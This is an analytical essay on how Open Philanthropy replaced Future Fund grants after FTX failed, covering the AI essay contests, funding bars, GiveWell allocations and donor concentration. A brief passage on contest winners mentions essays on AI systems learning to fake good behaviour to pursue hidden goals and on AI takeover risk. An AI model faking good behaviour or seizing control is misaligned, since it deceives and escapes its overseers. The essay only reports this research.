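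The Future Fund's money for SecureBio was meant to help it hire several key staff. SecureBio was working on screening orders for synthetic DNA, an early warning system for new pathogens, and better protective equipment for essential workers. When Open Philanthropy later recommended $570,000 for an early warning project led by Jeff Kaufman, it described the grant as following its November 2022 support. FTX failed that month, but the month alone does not show whether Open Philanthropy made the earlier grant in response to the failure or decided on it in the ten days before.

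Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records another $4 million over three years, awarded in November 2024. The two later grants total nearly four times what the Future Fund had promised SecureBio. By then, however, Open Philanthropy was funding a further stage of work, and SecureBio had two more years of results to show.

Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.6 million over three years for a separate research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose proposals had also interested the Future Fund. The money was mainly for studying the early detection of biological threats. Open Philanthropy had already supported the group in March 2021, so the grant continued an existing relationship, and nothing in the grant's description connects it to FTX.

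It is harder to tell whether Open Philanthropy replaced the Future Fund's commitment to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Future Fund had promised the Centre about $14 million for conferences, student groups and online resources. The month after the collapse, Open Philanthropy granted a similar sum to Effective Ventures, which housed the Centre. But Effective Ventures also housed other projects, and Open Philanthropy had funded it before FTX failed and might have made some of that grant anyway.

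The Future Fund had promised $2 million to the Swift Centre, a new forecasting organisation, to pay a director and a team of forecasters. The forecasters would predict trends in Our World in Data's charts and other matters important to the long-term future, and explain their reasons. Open Philanthropy later recommended $200,000 for the centre. The two amounts may not be directly comparable, because the Future Fund may have paid part of its grant and the two grants may have been for different amounts of work.

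HelixNano was to use its money for laboratory studies and a first human trial of its vaccine. It did not answer questions from Kahn in the week of the collapse, so it is unclear how much it had received. As a company, HelixNano could also sell shares to investors, which a university researcher or a charity cannot do.

Kettnaker had no such option. He began a four-year doctorate in the philosophy of computer science in October 2022, and the Future Fund's $158,000 grant was to cover fees of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000. At the exchange rate Howcroft used, the grant would have lasted a little under three years. He expected the money in time for his first end-of-term bill. When he read about FTX, he did not at first realise his own grant was in danger.

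His college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find new funding. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February. Howcroft does not mention whether he applied to Open Philanthropy. His subject was at best on the edge of the fields in its call, but he could have applied as someone whose promised grant had never arrived. If he had applied on the first day and Open Philanthropy had met its six-week target, he would have had an answer about a month before his deadline.

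### The two AI essay contests

The Future Fund had also promised prizes that nobody had yet won. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) invited essays that might change the fund's views about AI. The contest opened on 23 September and was due to run for three months. The organisers thought better answers about AI could save them from wasting hundreds of millions of dollars, and also wanted to test prizes as a way of giving money away.

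The largest prizes depended on how much an essay changed Beckstead's estimates of three probabilities. The rest of the team did not necessarily share his estimates. AGI here meant AI that could transform the economy about as much as cheap systems able to do any human job would.

| Question | Beckstead's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, will loss of control over it cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future? | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
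| Will AGI arrive by January 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by January 2100? | 60% | 30% | no prize |

An excellent essay could fail to move any of these numbers far enough. Beckstead and colleagues therefore offered two $200,000 prizes, one for an essay that became the standard reference on one of the questions and one for the standard critique of the fund's position. They also offered at least six smaller prizes, three of $50,000 and the rest of $15,000.

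The judges had to decide whether an essay had changed their own minds, and they might resist an argument that made their past grants look like a mistake. So the fund planned to have a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events, review some of the entries. If the panel thought an essay deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund had not awarded it one, the author would get at least $200,000.

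FTX failed about seven weeks into the contest. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity after resigning, told entrants that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Unlike grantees with signed agreements, the entrants had lost only a chance of winning money. But many had put weeks of work into an essay, and some might now never publish it.

On 21 November, ten days after the bankruptcy filing, Open Philanthropy promised a contest of its own for early 2023 (Schukraft 2022, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). It said this would be "a new contest, not a continuation" of the Future Fund's, with less prize money, different judges and different criteria for winning. It also said that the spirit and purpose would stay the same and that entrants to the Future Fund's contest should find it easy to adapt their essays. Beckstead encouraged them to save their work and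 submit it to the new contest.

Open Philanthropy formally launched its replacement for the Future Fund's contest in March 2023. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) called it a "spiritual successor" to the earlier competition. They kept the questions about AGI by 2043 and about loss of control, but dropped the one about AGI by 2100. Essays were eligible if they were first published after 23 September 2022, the day the Future Fund had opened its contest. The deadline was 31 May 2023, which gave anyone who had stopped writing in November time to finish.

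Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* fixed the prizes at two first prizes of $50,000, two second prizes of $37,500 and two third prizes of $25,000, totaling $225,000. The top prize was one-thirtieth of the Future Fund's, but the Future Fund had guaranteed only six of its smaller prizes, worth $195,000 in all, if no essay won a larger one. An entrant with a good essay who was hoping for a smaller prize therefore lost little by the change, while anyone who expected to win $500,000 or more by overturning Beckstead's estimates lost that chance.

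Open Philanthropy also removed the thresholds, so the best six essays would win even if none of them moved anyone's estimate by more than a few percentage points. Judges gave each essay two scores from 0 to 10, one for how far it changed their beliefs, weighted 67%, and one for how well it clarified the underlying concepts, weighted 33%.

All the judges were employees or contractors of Open Philanthropy, and no outside panel could overrule them. They first checked the essays without knowing who had written them, then chose at least 24 finalists, and then the winners. The lack of an outside check probably mattered less with $50,000 at stake instead of $1.5 million, but the contest was still open to the objection that a funder was grading criticism of its own beliefs.

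The contest drew 135 entries, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. One first prize went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that outpaces safety methods.

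David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that AI systems had less than a 1% chance of learning, by default, to fake good behaviour to pursue other goals later. Zach Freitas-Groff won the other second prize for using broadly comparable cases to estimate the risk of an AI takeover. The third prizes went to Michael Cohen, who argued that training AI to imitate people is probably safe, and to Alex Bates, who examined how uncertainty about the inputs affects forecasts of AI risk.

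At least four of the six essays gave reasons to expect AI later or to worry about it less, as one would hope from a contest meant to challenge a funder worried about AI. But Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not accept every argument, and sometimes liked an essay because it argued clearly, even though they rejected its conclusion. Such an essay could not have won one of the Future Fund's largest prizes, although it might have won $200,000 as the standard critique.

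Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had run from June to October 2022. Schukraft wrote that the results were the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament itself, but in December 2022, while most new longtermist commitments were on hold, it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research, 28 times the essay contest's prize money. Open Philanthropy wanted the kind of criticism that the Future Fund had tried to buy with prizes, but it mostly funded an organisation that could produce such work year after year.

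### The end of regranting

The Future Fund had set aside more than $100 million for its regranting trial, which was due to finish at the end of September 2022. By mid-June the regrantors had used about $31 million. The staff planned to review the results and guessed that the programme "should probably continue in some form". The fund closed about six weeks after the trial was due to end.

Open Philanthropy did not take over the regranting programme. In its emergency call, it invited applications from people who had lost grants, but it did not offer new budgets to the regrantors who had chosen them. Any new projects those regrantors found would have to seek funding elsewhere themselves.

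This mattered most for small grants. Regrantors had made 110 of the Future Fund's 119 awards below $50,000, and 60 of its 76 awards for AI. The smallest included more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research or study, mostly in AI safety. More than 30 others, of $1,450 to $175,000, helped people develop their skills or move into the field. Open Philanthropy's career transition grants were for the same sort of people, but they responded to one emergency and did not create a new way to find such people.

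Estimates of how many students lost money differ. One American grantee, judging by numbers in online groups, told Howcroft that hundreds of university students had grants of $10,000 to $50,000. The fund's count of small awards makes this doubtful, unless the number rose steeply over the summer or the grantee was also counting students funded through other organisations.

Some small projects lost their next funder as well. The Future Fund paid regrantors partly according to whether it later chose to fund the projects they had started. A $20,000 grant could therefore serve as a trial, and a project that did well might then receive a larger grant from the fund's own staff. After November, projects that had done well had to seek money from new funders that might never have heard of them.

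There was a reasonable case for continuing the regranting programme. It had saved the Future Fund staff time, and Open Philanthropy was short of staff. The Future Fund's team also thought it would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by dollar value, even without deferring to the regrantors. But 11 grants of $500,000 or more made up about $23 million of the $31 million regranted, so the team could have reached almost 80% by approving those and little else. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what the team thought of the small grants that only regrantors were likely to find.

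Open Philanthropy would also have had trouble delegating decisions under its new bar, because a hundred outsiders could not have compared each project with a private list of past grants. It could have given them fixed budgets and let them use their own standards, as the Future Fund had, but it would then have funded some projects below the bar while rejecting better ones itself.

### Field, size and earlier ties

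A project's field only partly explains whether its funding was replaced. Goldstein's and SecureBio's work fell within Open Philanthropy's programmes, while Kettnaker's may not have. But HelixNano's grant was labelled as biosecurity and has no known replacement. The Forecasting Research Institute received $6.3 million within weeks, although forecasting was not one of the three fields in the emergency call. Open Philanthropy later made forecasting a separate programme.

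Earlier ties to Open Philanthropy probably helped grantees. It already knew Effective Ventures and Esvelt's research group when FTX failed, so it didn't have to assess them from scratch, which would have helped when staff had so little time for each decision. This would also have favoured established organisations over people whom a regrantor had found a few months earlier, even if Open Philanthropy applied the same standard to both. A handful of cases is too few to estimate the size of this advantage, especially since grants to well-known organisations are the easiest to trace.

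Where both figures are available, Open Philanthropy never matched the Future Fund's amount. The Swift Centre received a tenth of what the Future Fund had promised, the essay contest had much smaller top prizes, and SecureBio eventually received several times its original promise. This is consistent with Open Philanthropy's stated plan to judge each application on its merits. A Future Fund promise might help a grantee start a conversation with Open Philanthropy, but it was a poor guide to how much money the grantee would receive.

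## The 2023 budget review

The ranking of past grants gave staff a funding bar, but Karnofsky had based the bar on a planning assumption that 30% to 50% of Open Philanthropy's money would go to longtermist work. During 2023, Open Philanthropy reviewed that split and made a recommendation to Tuna and Moskovitz. Berger announced the result in March 2024. Open Philanthropy would keep its higher bar for the Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio and try to roughly double its spending there.

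A funder that raises its bar usually rejects more projects and spends less. But Open Philanthropy's own assets had shrunk, and it also no longer expected a second very large funder in the field.

### Lost assets and a failed forecast

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about 40% by July 2022 and by roughly half over the whole year. By March 2024 they had regained half of the loss, which brought them to about three quarters of their level at the end of 2021. Much of the swing came from Meta's share price, and Moskovitz was gradually moving his money into other investments.

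In earlier years, a shortage of good projects had limited longtermist giving, so a grant for AI safety rarely came at the expense of one for malaria. By 2022 the longtermist programmes could put more money to use. Berger wrote that the trade-offs had become much more direct with almost half the assets gone.

The other loss was of money that Open Philanthropy had never controlled but had expected the Future Fund to grant. It had been predicting that the fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks, a prediction Berger called very wrong in hindsight. When the fund closed, Open Philanthropy's estimate of the field's future funding fell by more than half. The fund had given out only about $190 million, so almost all of this loss was of grants it had not yet made.

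### The argument from logarithmic returns

Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of the field's total funding. If V is the good done, F is the total funding and k is a constant, then

V = k × ln(F)

The good done by the next dollar is the slope of this curve, k/F. A 1% fall in funding therefore makes the next dollar about 1% more valuable, and halving the funding doubles its value. If expected funding falls from 100 to 45, the next dollar becomes about 2.2 times as valuable (100/45).

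On the same curve, one event can raise both the bar and the budget. Suppose the Future Fund was going to supply 55 of the 100 and Open Philanthropy the other 45. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy would have to spend the full 100 itself to bring the value of the next dollar back down to its old level. If it can afford only 67, it spends about 50% more than it had planned, and its bar also rises by about 50%, because the next dollar is still worth about 1.5 times what it was.

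Open Philanthropy's assets were lower than in 2021, so spending the extra 22 on catastrophic risks meant spending less on something else or using up the money sooner.

### How much weight the argument can bear

The missing 55 in the example was only a forecast. If Open Philanthropy had forecast correctly, it would have valued its longtermist grants more highly from the start. It therefore had good reason to correct its plan after the collapse, but the size of the correction depends on how sure it had been of the forecast.

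If Open Philanthropy had thought the Future Fund equally likely to give 110 or nothing, the average would still be 55, but the field's total would be either 155 or 45. The expected value of the next dollar would then be the average of k/155 and k/45, or about 0.0143k. After the collapse, it would be k/45, or about 0.0222k. The increase would be a factor of about 1.55 instead of 2.2, because the earlier estimate would already have allowed for the chance that the money would never come. Berger gave the change in expected funding but not the range of outcomes behind it.

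Actual giving also fell by less than forecast. If the Future Fund was supplying 40% of the effective altruism community's longtermist grants in 2022, and the value of grants rises logarithmically with their total, its end made the next dollar about 1.7 times as valuable (100/60).

The curve is an assumption. A more general version makes the value of the next dollar proportional to 1/F^η, where η (eta) measures how quickly returns fall as funding grows. Returns are logarithmic when η is 1. The table shows how much the results depend on η.

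| η | Value of the next dollar after funding falls from 100 to 45 | Share of spending left if the bar doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times as high | 25% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 2.2 times as high | 50% |
| 2 | 4.9 times as high | 71% |

Returns are logarithmic only if the amount of worthwhile work available halves each time the cost-effectiveness bar doubles. A commenter on the forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* worked out that this happens when the money a field can absorb at each level of cost-effectiveness is inversely proportional to the square of that level. The commenter had no idea whether real causes fit this pattern and left that question to people who work on them.

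In the ranking of past grants, about 55% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist dollars passed the new bar. If returns were logarithmic, the bar had risen by a factor of 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The range of 40% to 70% gives a factor between 1.4 and 2.5. These rough estimates are close to the 2.2 in the example but do not confirm it, because staff had chosen the cutoff partly by intuition and partly to fit a budget.

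Berger added the condition that better opportunities get funded first. In the invented example of five projects, the first funder's bar rose because the second funder had been paying for B, one of the best. If the second funder had instead been paying for E, the weakest, the first would already have been supporting A, B and C. It would continue to support them, and its bar would stay at 7.

It matters whether the Future Fund's grants were more like B or more like E, and Open Philanthropy found some of both. It expected to reject many of the grantees left without funding, but Berger reported that their applications led to strong opportunities across the portfolio. This supports the conclusion that the next longtermist dollar probably became more valuable, but a factor of two is only a guess.

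### Why global health lost more

A fall in assets raises the bar in every field, but some fields lose much more money than others. Berger and Favaloro illustrated this in 2022 with two hypothetical charities. The first distributes bednets. Its first $10 million might do 1,100 units of good per dollar and its next $10 million 1,000, because the money would go to an area with slightly less malaria. It would receive $20 million at a bar of 950, but only $10 million at a bar of 1,050. The second charity researches malaria, and its second $10 million would do far less good than its first, so it would receive $10 million at either bar.

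The last column of the table shows the same effect. Doubling the bar cuts spending by three-quarters where returns fall slowly, as with bednets, but by less than a third where they fall quickly.

Berger thought that most catastrophic risk grants were, like the research charity, either far above or far below the bar, so a fall in assets should hit GHW harder. This is hard to reconcile with the ranking, in which about 45% of past longtermist dollars fell below the new bar. For so much money to fall below it, either the bar had risen a great deal or the grants were less spread out than Berger thought. The Wytham Abbey evaluation also suggests a large rise in the bar.

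The GHW bar nearly doubled from its July 2022 level, to roughly 2,100 in October 2023, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025). It rose because Open Philanthropy had lower assets, was moving money between its programmes, and had found better projects to fund.

Open Philanthropy cut its funding for GiveWell's recommended charities the most. It had allocated them $300 million for 2021 and $350 million for 2022, after tentatively planning $500 million. It then promised $300 million for 2023 to 2025, or $100 million a year, the same as in 2020. It planned to maintain or increase spending on its own Global Health and Wellbeing programmes, such as animal welfare and research into new drugs and vaccines.

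GiveWell (2023) explained that Open Philanthropy's opinion of GiveWell's recommendations had not changed. But Open Philanthropy had already committed about 75% of the money it expected to spend on its own GHW programmes in 2024, which left less to give through GiveWell. Open Philanthropy also thought its bar for funding might end up slightly higher than GiveWell's. In 2021 GiveWell had expanded its research in the hope of raising $1 billion a year by 2025, and it now had more good projects than it had money to fund.

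The cut was a serious loss if the money did less good elsewhere. GiveWell thought some of the projects it could not fund would save a life for about $7,500. At that rate, the $250 million difference between 2022 and the new annual amount would save about 33,000 lives a year if all of it went to life-saving programmes.

Part of the reasoning for the cut looked weaker two years later. In 2023 Open Philanthropy expected a gap of up to about 30% between its own bar and GiveWell's, with a wide margin of error. In 2025 the two organisations assessed a new sample of each other's grants. Open Philanthropy's estimates for its own grants were about three times as high as GiveWell's, up from 1.27 times in the 2022 exercise. Open Philanthropy gave equal weight to both sets of researchers and revised its estimate of how much of the benefit from GiveWell's grants came through better health. Together, these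 changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better.

If a GiveWell grant was 30% below Open Philanthropy's bar in 2023, raising its value by 44% would have brought it almost exactly to the bar (0.70 × 1.44 = 1.01). Coefficient Giving warned against taking such estimates literally, and GiveWell trusted them even less. Open Philanthropy had less to give, so it would probably have given GiveWell less anyway, but a cut of more than two-thirds would have been harder to justify.

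### What Open Philanthropy decided

Open Philanthropy planned to double its GCR spending, but would spend more only if it found enough projects above the higher bar. It wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" that Berger saw in some of the FTX-era funding.

Berger estimated that the amount of fundable work above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year as more people joined the field. At that rate, it would double in about 1.7 years. Doubling over three years requires growth of only 26% a year, so the plan could still work if growth slowed considerably. Early evidence suggested that growth was already slowing. If it stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to either lower the bar or move the money to another portfolio, and it had not decided which.

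The surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT also influenced the review. It had made AI risk less neglected, but Berger still saw little other philanthropic money going to it. Governments had become much more willing to act. Berger had come to expect larger effects from AI, while some of his colleagues had expected rapid progress all along. The surge was unrelated to FTX, so the collapse accounts for only part of the shift towards catastrophic risks.

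One reader of Berger's forum post complained that it covered the split between the two portfolios but again left out the split between people and animals within GHW. The criticism was fair, because the review was meant to direct money to wherever it would do the most good. The review also settled less than its length might suggest, since the new plans stayed within the range Open Philanthropy had publicly discussed for years, and Open Philanthropy expected to revisit the allocation before the end of 2026.

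### Too few people to spend the money

Berger blamed slow hiring for the small increase in GCR grantmaking in 2023. Between 2019 and 2022, grants across the portfolio had grown more than sevenfold while the number of programme staff had only doubled, so each person was handling about three and a half times as much money.

The argument from logarithmic returns does not account for limited staff time. It values the next dollar as if someone had already found a project for it. When staff have no time to investigate more projects, a higher value per dollar makes another grantmaker more useful, but it does not increase the amount of money granted.

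Open Philanthropy grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 during 2024. It also looked for a senior outsider with long experience in technical AI safety, but did not find one. Peter Favaloro took over its technical AI safety grants late in the year. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) said that technical AI safety spending had been "too slow" and that Open Philanthropy was now trying to catch up. Spending was slow partly because of the hiring trouble. Disappointment with earlier technical grants had also made the work a lower priority, and Open Philanthropy had been slow to see that more capable AI models were making the research more productive.

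Grants for technical AI safety then rose quickly. A late 2025 job notice from Coefficient Giving, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, put the team's grants at $40 million in 2024 and projected more than $130 million for 2025. Berger later gave final figures of $46 million and $157 million for the two years. The table shows these alongside Open Philanthropy's total giving.

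| Year | Total giving | Technical AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about $400 million | – |
| 2022 | over $650 million | about $25 million (Cotra's estimate) |
| 2023 | over $750 million | – |
| 2024 | about $650 million | $46 million |
| 2025 | over $1 billion | $157 million |
| 2026 | about $2 billion (forecast) | – |

Total giving fell in 2024, the first full year after the review. The 2026 forecast comes from Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The recent totals include a growing amount from other donors, so they overstate the increase in Moskovitz and Tuna's giving.

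The 2025 increase began with a call for proposals on technical research, for which Open Philanthropy simplified its approval process. The team made more than 200 grants that year. In late 2025 it still had only three grantmakers, or one for every $52 million, and it was turning away promising proposals because it lacked the time to investigate them fully.

In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Staff could renew and enlarge existing grants fairly quickly, or spend much longer helping to create new organisations that might absorb large sums in 2027 and 2028. Many of Open Philanthropy's best grants had gone to organisations that did not exist until its staff recruited a founder. A funder cannot find such projects by going through a list of existing options, even if its next dollar would do a great deal of good. By September 2026 Open Philanthropy was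 running Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects.

Even so, by May 2026 its AI staff expected to direct around $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work during the year. That would be about five times the roughly $200 million that Open Philanthropy gave to all longtermist work in 2022, far above the goal of doubling. This was possible because Good Ventures' assets had recovered, rising by about 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025. If they started from roughly 75% of their 2021 level, they ended about 12% above it.

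### A new forecast of other people's money

The GHW cuts did not last either. In December 2025 Open Philanthropy promised $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 and lowered the GHW bar slightly, to about 2,000. Seven months later it raised the promise to $1 billion and cut the bar to about 1,000, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) announced $1.5 billion more for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. Together with the 2026 money, these commitments average $1.5 billion a year, 15 times the rate set in 2023.

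GiveWell's charities gained the most when the bar fell, for the same reason they had lost the most when it rose. Open Philanthropy also wanted to spend before other donors arrived. If much more money is coming, the best projects will soon have funders, and a dollar saved will do less good than one spent now. Spending early also gives charities time to hire and expand. This reasoning reverses the logarithmic argument of 2023, but it also depends on a forecast of what other people will give.

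Much of the expected money would come from the AI boom. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that spending 10% of those assets a year would come to roughly $40 billion.

Open Philanthropy was more open about the uncertainty in its funding forecast than it had been about the Future Fund. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the forecast as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of some very volatile assets, the share that will soon go to philanthropy, and the share of that which will go to global health and wellbeing. If each is half its expected value, only an eighth of the expected money will arrive. Open Philanthropy thought future funding was as likely to be much larger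 than expected as to be low or zero.

The chance of an unexpectedly large sum only partly offsets the chance of nothing. Suppose a field's future funding will be either 50 or 150, with equal chances. If the value of funding is logarithmic, a saved dollar is worth k/50 in the first case and k/150 in the second, where k is a constant, for an average of 0.0133k. If funding were certain to be 100, a saved dollar would be worth 0.01k. The uncertainty makes savings a third more valuable, so a funder should save more than the average forecast implies. Open Philanthropy may still have been right to spend faster, especially as charities need time to grow.

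Eric Dalva, a forum user, objected to the larger GiveWell commitment for a different reason. He thought that over ten years donations to AI safety, biosecurity and several other causes would do much more good than donations to global health. Someone pointed out in reply that Open Philanthropy had far more to give than the $1 billion, so the commitment might not take anything from those causes. That is plausible as long as a shortage of grantmakers and projects limits AI spending, though money spent on bednets in 2026 cannot be spent on AI work in 2030.

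Open Philanthropy did not present the July or November commitment as the outcome of the review it had promised by the end of 2026. As of early December, it had apparently not announced a new split between the two portfolios.

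## What the episode showed about reliance on few donors

### How concentrated the money was

In mid-2022, people expected two fortunes to supply most of effective altruism's money. Forbes put Bankman-Fried's at $24 billion, and in November a forum user estimated that the total had peaked at close to $50 billion. Most of the rest belonged to Tuna and Moskovitz. Moskovitz wrote on Twitter on 20 November that Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth was about right but left out roughly $3 billion in foundations.

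Grants are a better measure of reliance on donors than fortunes are, because the Future Fund gave away less than 1% of what Bankman-Fried supposedly owned. The same forum user guessed that 50% to 80% of the FTX Foundation's grants were longtermist. If that share held for the Future Fund's $190 million, its longtermist grants would total $95 million to $152 million, compared with roughly $200 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

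Two much smaller funds belonged to EA Funds. The Long-Term Future Fund made about $9.1 million of grants in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* by Asya Bergal (2023), the fund's chair at the time. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism community, recommended $11.3 million in 2022, according to Barnes and Zhang. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also funded this work. It would add $35 million to the total if it gave as much in 2022 as in 2025.

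| Period | Grants counted | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Longtermist work and community growth | 49% to 63% |
| 2022, leaving out the Future Fund | Longtermist work and community growth | 78% to 91% |
| 2025 | AI safety | about 72% |
| 2026 (expected) | AI safety | about 56% |

The lower figures for 2022 include the $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the upper ones exclude it. The second row is also the best guide to 2023, when Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks hardly grew. Around the end of 2024, someone who had advised on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding. Organisations that Good Ventures was willing to support often got 80% of their funding from it.

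*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders and what each gave or expects to give in 2025 and 2026. Open Philanthropy accounts for $400 million of about $554 million in 2025, and $1 billion of about $1.8 billion in 2026. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total, so ten equal funders would score 10. The funders in the bulletin score about 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026.

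These shares are rough because many of the bulletin's amounts are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The total may also be too low. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. If the true total for 2025 was $750 million, Open Philanthropy's share was 53%.

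Open Philanthropy's giving no longer comes entirely from one couple. Donors other than Good Ventures provided more than $200 million of what it directed in 2025, across all causes. The share of grants that one organisation chooses can therefore differ from the share that one donor funds, and the two matter for different reasons.

### Three different risks

A field with few donors can suffer when one of them fails, several lose wealth at once, or one donor decides which projects exist.

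Having more donors mainly protects a field against the failure of any one of them. If each donor has a 10% chance of failing over some period, a field with a single donor has a 10% chance of losing all its funding. With two donors who give equal amounts and fail independently, that chance falls to 1%, although the chance of losing half is 18%. The average loss is 10% either way, but a field can usually recover more easily from losing half its money than from losing all of it.

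More donors help much less if their fortunes rise and fall together. Suppose a field has n donors of equal size, each donor's giving varies by a typical amount σ (its standard deviation, as a share of the average), and ρ is the correlation between any two donors' giving. The field's total then varies by

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

If each donor's giving varies by 40% (σ) and the donors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), having five donors reduces the variation in total funding to 18%. If the correlation is 0.6, as it might be among people who all own technology shares, five donors reduce the variation only to 33%, and a hundred donors to 31%.

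The Future Fund disappeared in a week in 2022, but the field would have had a bad year even without the fraud. Open Philanthropy's assets had already fallen steeply, and small donors were giving less too. EA Funds attributed the decline in its donations partly to falls in crypto and technology shares.

The response made the field more dependent on one organisation's judgement. Before November 2022, applicants whom Open Philanthropy turned down could try the Future Fund. Afterwards, they faced a higher bar at Open Philanthropy, based on a private list, and had no other funder of similar size to ask. The two funders' judgements had never been fully independent, since Beckstead had run longtermist grantmaking at Open Philanthropy before he led the Future Fund. Still, the Future Fund had let more than a hundred outsiders choose grants. Open Philanthropy could hardly have helped without gaining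 influence, because the only quick way to replace a lost grant was for its own staff to approve a new one.

### EA Funds loses one funder and tries to leave another

EA Funds could have offered applicants a second opinion, but in December 2022 it was slow to assess and pay grants, and some of its Infrastructure Fund's grantees had heard of a pause.

EA Funds was legally part of Effective Ventures, which had taken millions of dollars from FTX and might have to repay them. One forum commenter considered the worst case for a donor, in which FTX had been insolvent all along, Effective Ventures had no good defence, and the claims exceeded its unrestricted assets. Creditors could then take donations to EA Funds if Effective Ventures had failed to keep them legally separate, as some Catholic dioceses had failed to do with donations before they went bankrupt. The commenter decided not to give through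 Effective Ventures that year.

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and was also part of Effective Ventures, answered that both Effective Ventures charities would be solvent even without their FTX money. Both survived after repaying $26.8 million. But for some weeks, one donor's failure had delayed grants and deterred donors at a fund that had many other supporters, so a fund needs the organization that legally hosts it to be secure, as well as a variety of donors.

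EA Funds was also closely tied to Open Philanthropy. Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, described the connections in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023). Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund while working at Open Philanthropy. Max Daniel, who chaired the Infrastructure Fund, joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Claire Zabel supervised both of them there, sat on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity and regularly advised Parikh.

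Open Philanthropy paid all of EA Funds' operating costs and a substantial part of the two funds' grant budgets. It gave the Infrastructure Fund one grant of $4.9 million to pass on, equal to about 44% of the total the fund recommended in 2022. Open Philanthropy attached few conditions, and most of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from elsewhere. But some fund managers thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than Parikh or Open Philanthropy's grantmaker thought necessary, even though the funder had not asked them to defer.

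### The separation of 2023

Parikh announced on 2 August 2023 that EA Funds and Open Philanthropy would separate. Daniel stepped down that day, and Bergal planned to leave in October. Parikh and Open Philanthropy had both become more interested in having an independent funder after the Future Fund closed. Parikh hoped the separation would bring a wider range of views, make small and medium-sized projects less reliant on one funder, and make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. EA Funds could also support work that it valued more highly than Open Philanthropy did.

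Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a match. For six months it would add $2 for every $1 that the public gave to either fund, up to $3.5 million per fund. It would not match gifts from very large donors, such as anyone who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel explained that matching those gifts could make the funds more dependent on the field's existing major donors.

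The match let people outside Open Philanthropy decide how much of its money the two funds should get. Zabel said the money would otherwise probably have gone to Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants, so the match did not increase the field's total funding by the amount Open Philanthropy put in.

Parikh estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund could spend $1 million a month on projects above its bar. The fund expected $120,000 a month in donations, or $360,000 with Open Philanthropy's match, leaving a shortfall of $3.84 million over six months. Because the match was limited to $3.5 million, the fund needed about $1.8 million in extra donations to fill the gap. Parikh's estimate of $1.27 million was too low, because it would have brought public donations to about $2 million and required a match of about $4 million.

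By 21 December 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had raised the $1.75 million in public donations it needed to use its whole match. When Barnes and Zhang wrote their report, the Infrastructure Fund had raised only $540,000 and used about 30% of its match.

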